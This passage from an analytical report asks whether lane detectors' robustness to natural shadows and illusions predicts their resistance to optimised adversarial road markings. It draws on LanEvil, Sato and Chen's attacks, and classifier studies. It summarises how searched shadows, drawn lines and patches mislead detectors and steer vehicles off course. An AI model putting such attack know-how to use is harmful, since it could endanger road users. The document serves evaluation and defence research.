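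The sign experiments show how much that choice can matter. Wang and colleagues set the shadow's darkness to the median of a collection of ordinary shadows, then searched for an outline that would fool the classifier. The resulting shadows fooled an undefended classifier about 90% of the time. Training on shadowed signs reduced the rate to 72%, and also giving the classifier a map of the image's edges reduced it to 22%. The search needed an average of 126 attempts against the first defence and 456 against the second, whereas a tree's shadow falls on a sign without any such search.

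Appearance, cause and selection can vary separately, as these examples show.

| Pattern | Appearance | Cause | How its shape was selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railing shadow on a street | Ordinary | Sunlight | Nobody selected it for its effect |
| Railing shadow in LanEvil | Ordinary | Simulated sunlight | Researchers adjusted it by eye to resemble paint |
| Stripes in Mohajer Ansari and colleagues | Ordinary to most viewers | Sunlight | A search for shapes that mislead detectors |
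| Dirty-road patch | Ordinary dirt | A printed surface | A search for shading that misleads a detector |

A lane detector receives only pixels, so someone training it to reject false lines can use both accidental stripes of sunlight and stripes chosen to look like lane lines.

How the shadows were chosen matters most when interpreting a test score, because the success rate of selected shadows doesn't show how often ordinary ones cause errors. Calling both "natural" because they consist of sunlight makes it easy to confuse the two rates. It would be clearer to call the stripes natural in appearance and cause but adversarially selected.

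Researchers can also select patterns more or less heavily, so papers should report how many patterns they tried and what share worked. CLRerNet accepted about one in eight of the 2,000 stripe shapes as lane lines, which suggests that harmful shapes needn't be rare. But the researchers chose which shapes to include, and real railings may seldom cast similar ones. Estimating the risk on the road would require recording the stripes that railings, fences and wires actually cast, without first picking out those that look most like paint.

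## Does robustness to natural conditions predict robustness to optimised markings?

This question combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the detectors that cope best with shadow, glare and rain are also the hardest to attack. The second is that training a detector to handle either natural conditions or optimised markings also helps it handle the other.

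A larger network that finds lines better everywhere might rank first on tests of both shadows and adversarial markings, even without training for either. A shadow benchmark would then help a buyer choose a detector. But training on shadows might raise every detector's shadow score and leave attacks as successful as before, in which case the benchmark would mislead a developer who used it to check progress on security.

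### Average error and worst error

Let e(s) be a detector's error under condition s, such as a shadow of a particular shape. A test of natural conditions estimates

average error = the sum of p(s) × e(s) over all naturally occurring conditions,

where p(s) is the share of the time that condition s occurs. An attacker cares about

worst error = the largest e(s) for any s in the allowed set.

The allowed set contains every marking the attacker could make within limits on size, colour and position, regardless of how often such markings occur naturally.

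Suppose there are 1,000 equally common shadow shapes and a detector fails completely on 10 of them. Its average error is 1%, so it scores 99%, but its worst error is 100%, the same as for a detector that fails on all 1,000. Fixing nine of the 10 failures would raise the score to 99.9% but leave the worst error at 100%.

The average does matter to an attacker who searches at random. When 1% of shapes do harm, k random attempts include a harmful one with probability 1 − 0.99^k, so a 95% chance of success takes 299 attempts, compared with 29 when 10% of shapes do harm. That difference might discourage someone who had to paint each attempt on a real road, but hardly someone who could test shapes on a copy of the detector. A guided search is usually faster, because it uses earlier results to choose the next attempt. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the 2026 revision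 of the sunlight study, used a genetic algorithm to choose its stripes this way.

The allowed set may also contain markings that never occur naturally, such as a single line at an angle that no fence's shadow would have. A detector could handle every natural shadow and still fail on that line. A detector could also resist the allowed markings but fail in glare, because glare can wash out a whole road and a patch of grey stains can't.

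### Do the four attacked detectors rank alike?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. For n detectors without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give values scattered around 0.

In Sato and Chen's study, the order by clean accuracy is LaneATT, SCNN, UFLD, PolyLaneNet. Under the full-access patch, these detectors rank third, first, fourth and second. The differences in rank are −2, 1, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. The next table gives this and other rank correlations, which are new calculations from Sato and Chen's results and do not appear in the paper. A positive value means that detectors that did better without an attack also tended to do better under it.

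| Ranking without an attack | Ranking under attack | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy, query-only patch | 1 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, drawn line | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, full-access patch | 0 |
| F1 | F1, query-only patch | 1 |
| F1 | F1, drawn line | 0.2 |
| F1 | F1, full-access patch | 0.4 |
| Failures when steering | Drawn-line success when steering | 0.2 |
| Failures when steering | The same, with the best line from any of the four searches | −0.4 |
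| Accuracy | Drawn-line success when steering | −0.8 |

The perfect agreement for the query-only patch mostly reflects how weak that attack was. It lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average, too little to change the order of the detectors from that of their clean scores. The drawn line lowered accuracy by about 17 points and the full-access patch by 36, and the order changed under these stronger attacks.

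The value for the drawn line is higher, at 0.8, but it falls to 0.2 when F1 replaces accuracy. PolyLaneNet has by far the lowest clean F1 (50%), but its F1 under the drawn line is the second highest (43%, behind LaneATT's 63%). The steering result is also sensitive to the choice of test lines. It is 0.2 when each detector is tested on the lines found by its own search, and −0.4 when each is tested on the most successful lines from any search.

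Four detectors are also too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well one time in six. A correlation of −0.8 or lower, like the one in the last row, is equally likely by chance. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24.

The table tests whether general skill at finding lines predicts resistance to attack, not whether robustness to corruption does. Its images without an attack show ordinary highways, and its failures without an attack happened on ordinary commutes. General skill was a good guide to shadow scores on CULane in 2017, so it may be a rough substitute for robustness to shadow. But the table wouldn't show whether a detector was especially good in shadow.

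### The three detectors that LanEvil also tested

LanEvil measured robustness to illusions directly, and three of its detectors are the same types that Sato and Chen attacked. The table compares the drops that Zhang and colleagues measured with the success rate of the drawn line when steering, which was 90% for LaneATT, 83% for UFLD and 58% for SCNN. The correlations and relative drops were again calculated for this report.

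| Loss on LanEvil | LaneATT | UFLD | SCNN | ρ with drawn-line success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all illusions | 5.32 | 4.44 | 4.05 | 1 |
| Accuracy, shadow only | 6.59 | 6.27 | 4.95 | 1 |
| F1, all illusions | 10.85 | 8.08 | 11.49 | −0.5 |
| F1, shadow only | 12.12 | 10.13 | 14.50 | −0.5 |
| F1, shadow only, as a share of clean F1 | 20% | 28% | 29% | −1 |

Ranking the detectors by how much accuracy they lose to illusions gives the same order as ranking them by how easily they are steered off course. The order is exactly reversed if the loss is measured by relative drop in F1, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either perfect agreement or perfect disagreement.

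There was arguably more reason in advance to trust F1, because it also counts the extra lines that a drawn line can cause, but it shows a relationship in the wrong direction. The agreement by accuracy is also odd, because it compares an image score from one study with a steering result from the other. On images, the drawn line lowered accuracy by 29 points for UFLD, 17 for SCNN and 16 for LaneATT, and that order has a correlation of −0.5 with the accuracy drops on LanEvil.

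This comparison can't support a claim in either direction. Three detectors can be ranked in only six orders, so two rankings have a one-in-six probability of matching by chance. The detectors also differed between the two studies. Sato and Chen used versions trained on TuSimple, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on simulated images, and LaneATT had a larger base network in the attack study (ResNet-34 rather than ResNet-18). All three detectors did badly even on LanEvil's clean images.

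### What training on LanEvil showed

The evidence about training is a little better because it comes from comparing versions of the same detector. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT and UFLD with several defences and measured how accuracy changed on images with illusions. Two of the defences represent the two kinds of robustness fairly well.

PGD adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate changes to an image. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, and the training repeats the following steps:

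1. For a training image, calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error.
2. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error.
3. If any pixel has moved further than a fixed limit, bring it back to the limit.
4. After several rounds of this, train the network on the altered image with the original, correct lane lines.

LanEvil's own defence, attention area mixing, instead uses difficulties already in the images. It takes regions that seem to have misled the detector and blends them into the detector's training images.

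PGD training lowered accuracy under LanEvil's illusions by 1.45 points on average, while attention area mixing raised it by 3.76. Zhang and colleagues conclude that environmental illusions differ from adversarial noise and need their own defences. The PGD result suggests that robustness to attack does not automatically carry over to shadows and reflections.

This result is less decisive than it looks because the paper doesn't give the detectors' scores on clean images. PGD training often lowers a network's accuracy on those images. If the two detectors lost 3 points on clean images and 1.45 on images with illusions, then the drop caused by the illusions shrank, and PGD training made the detectors more robust in that sense. The missing scores could also make attention area mixing look more protective than it is, since part of its gain may come from finding lines better in all images.

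PGD noise is also a poor model of a road marking. It makes tiny changes to the whole image, while a drawn line makes a large change to a small part of it, so training a detector against the noise doesn't expose it to changes like the line. A closer test would train on optimised lines or patches and then measure the score under shadow. *Securing the Lane* trained segmentation models on attacked images, but its results don't include a comparable score for shadows or glare.

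The LanEvil experiments leave open whether robustness to natural conditions predicts robustness to optimised markings, which is the question that matters most for the use of natural benchmarks. Nobody seems to have attacked the detectors trained with attention area mixing. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks with lane-like markings from the scope of their 2026 paper.

The nearest evidence comes from Sato's 2022 experiment, which trained the four attacked detectors further on ordinary highway images. The extra training improved LaneATT and PolyLaneNet on clean scenes but did not make the detectors harder to attack. Their mean drift under the full-access patch rose from 0.54 to 0.60 metres, and no detector's drift fell by more than a centimetre. The images were not chosen for shadows or bad weather, so training on images of difficult roads might have a different effect.

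### The case for a link: errors in noise and nearby errors

Researchers have studied the two kinds of robustness much more thoroughly in image classifiers, which assign a whole picture to a category. The best argument that the two are linked is in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which treats every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The images the classifier gets wrong occupy some region of that space. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the space around a clean image this region fills, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the region's nearest point is to that image.

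For a linear classifier, whose error region has a flat boundary, one quantity determines the other. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy image is much further from the clean one, at σ√n for n pixel values. The small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 values, which gives a distance of 5.54. A 1% error rate under random changes of size 5.54 therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

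Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors their searches located were roughly as far away as this formula predicts. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier with error rate μ in noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, so no other design can improve on this limit.

So average and worst-case error are connected here, but the formula shows that the worst case improves slowly as the average improves. Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.31. Reducing it to one in a million, which would look perfect on any benchmark, only doubles the original distance. A developer could therefore keep raising the average score for years and gain little resistance to attack.

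Both adversarial training and training with random noise improved the overall score on the common-corruption benchmark, and noise training also gave some protection against attacks. Adversarial training helped most with blur. But both methods lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained classifier was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the one trained normally.

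### The case against: gains that don't carry over

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. They trained one classifier on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, contrast loss and rotation, and others on adversarial examples. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss. The table shows some of the results, and in its last row the attacker has full access to the classifier.

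| Alteration | Ordinary training | Trained on common perturbations | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Mean of ten perturbations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on common perturbations nearly eliminated the loss they cause but gave practically no protection against attack. A classifier could therefore go from mediocre to excellent on a natural benchmark while remaining practically as easy to attack.

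In the other direction, the mean stayed at 0.85 because gains and losses cancelled out. PGD training made models much more robust to noise and blur but less robust to changes in contrast and brightness, which is almost exactly what Ford and colleagues found. The two papers differ more in how they summarise the results than in the results themselves. Whether adversarial training "improves corruption robustness" depends largely on how many kinds of noise and blur are included in the test.

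For lane detection, the list should probably include more contrast and brightness changes. Lower accuracy under these changes would fit the poor result of PGD training on LanEvil, but lower accuracy on clean images would explain it equally well.

Laugros and colleagues also found that robustness carries over between similar perturbations. A classifier trained on any one of four kinds of blur scored at least 0.89 on the other three. Robustness carried over much less between dissimilar perturbations. Training on every perturbation except Gaussian noise raised the score under Gaussian noise only from 0.81 to 0.83. The similarity between two perturbations may therefore matter more than whether one is natural and the other deliberate.

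### Separating robustness from general skill

A better classifier tends to score higher on every test, so two robustness scores can rise together even if neither has anything to do with robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this across 204 classifiers. Their measure is

effective robustness = accuracy on the harder images − accuracy expected from the clean score,

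where the expected value comes from a curve fitted to ordinary classifiers. CULane's 2017 results allow the same calculation. SCNN scored 66.9 in shadow when its normal score predicted 65.3, so its effective robustness to shadow was 1.6 points.

The researchers compared classifiers' effective robustness, which excludes the effect of general skill, on a newly collected set of real photographs and on two common artificial tests. The correlations with the photograph results were small, at 0.24 for computed corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. By this measure, a classifier's resistance to attack did not predict how well it handled unfamiliar real images. Each artificial test was compared only with the new photographs, so these figures don't show whether corruption scores predict attack scores.

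One of the study's natural tests came closer to measuring worst error, because it scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst among about 20 neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained classifiers did well on this test, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But they started from lower clean scores, and on the worst frames they were still less accurate than an ordinary network of the same type, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. Perhaps adversarial training protects against worst cases whether they come from an attacker or from ordinary variation between video frames. LanEvil's users could score the worst frame of each recording as well as the average.

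### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that robustness to image corruption can change without a change in adversarial robustness. The experiment progressively narrowed the layer that a network's internal representation passed through. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness was low throughout and didn't depend on the width. The paper treats this as evidence that attacks exploit something other than a general lack of capacity. However, adversarial robustness may have stayed flat partly because it was already near the bottom and had little room to fall.

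Theory suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple classifier with two features. The core feature always agrees with the correct answer, while the spurious one usually does but sometimes misleads. Each has a separability m, which is higher the easier the feature is to read. If the classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight of τ, its accuracy is

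½ × [1 + erf((m₁ ± τm₂) ÷ √(2(m₁ + τ²m₂)))],

with a plus sign when the two features agree and a minus sign when they conflict. Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1.

In a road example with invented numbers, a classifier decides whether a stripe is paint. The core feature is the texture of paint, which is hard to see (m₁ = 1), and the spurious feature is brightness, which is easy to see (m₂ = 4), with τ = 0.5. The classifier is right 98% of the time when brightness and texture agree, but only 24% of the time when they conflict, as with a stripe of sunlight on bare asphalt. If they agree on 95% of stripes, average accuracy is still about 95%.

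Wang and colleagues found that adversarial changes to the training data can increase or reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. One common type of change reduced that reliance when the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the answer. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the core feature was easy to read. If the same holds for lane detection, adversarial training would help on fresh paint but may backfire on worn paint. This is speculative, because the experiments used artificial data and linear classifiers.

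The most encouraging result from driving comes from *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024). Training a complete driving model to resist attacks also improved its performance under snow, frost, spatter, low contrast and two kinds of noise, lowering the average error in its planned path by 0.15. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make a model worse at handling low contrast, as the classifier studies found it did. But all six conditions were computer-generated corruptions, and none looks like a false lane line.

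### Would lane markings behave differently?

Almost all the classifier evidence concerns tiny changes to thousands of pixels, but a drawn line is much simpler. Sato and Chen's search described it by its start point, end point and width, five numbers in total. In the linear case, the gap between average and worst error depends heavily on how many numbers the attacker can vary. With 3,072 numbers, a typical random change is about 24 times as large as the distance to the nearest error. With five, a typical random change has a size of 2.24σ and the nearest error is 2.33σ away, so there is practically no gap.

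This suggests that a good natural benchmark could predict resistance to simple drawn lines better than resistance to the dirty-road patch, which has far more adjustable values. The four-detector results are inconclusive. By accuracy, the clean ranking agrees better with the ranking under the drawn line (0.8) than under the full-access patch (0), but by F1 it agrees better with the ranking under the patch (0.4 against 0.2). Real detectors may also respond very nonlinearly to a line's position and angle.

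A stripe of sunlight through a railing and a line drawn on the road resemble each other more than either resembles rain or camera noise. If robustness carries over between similar patterns, as it did between kinds of blur, the most useful test for predicting resistance to drawn lines would be how often a detector reports a line along a shadow, and training on such shadows would be the most likely to help. Scores for night, snow or blur would then be of little use for predicting resistance to attacks. This is still a hypothesis, though a fairly plausible one.

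No published experiment seems to have run both kinds of test on the same trained lane detectors, but a researcher could do so with existing tools. LanEvil has editable scenes, matched clean recordings and a working connection to OpenPilot, and the drawn-line search needs only the detector's output. The researcher could measure each detector's false lines under LanEvil's shadows, run the line search in the same scenes, and compare the rankings after correcting for clean scores. The main obstacle is finding enough detectors, since the study would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' seven designs, six of them with four sizes of base network, would supply 25, but versions of the same design probably share many weaknesses, so they would provide less evidence than 25 independent detectors.
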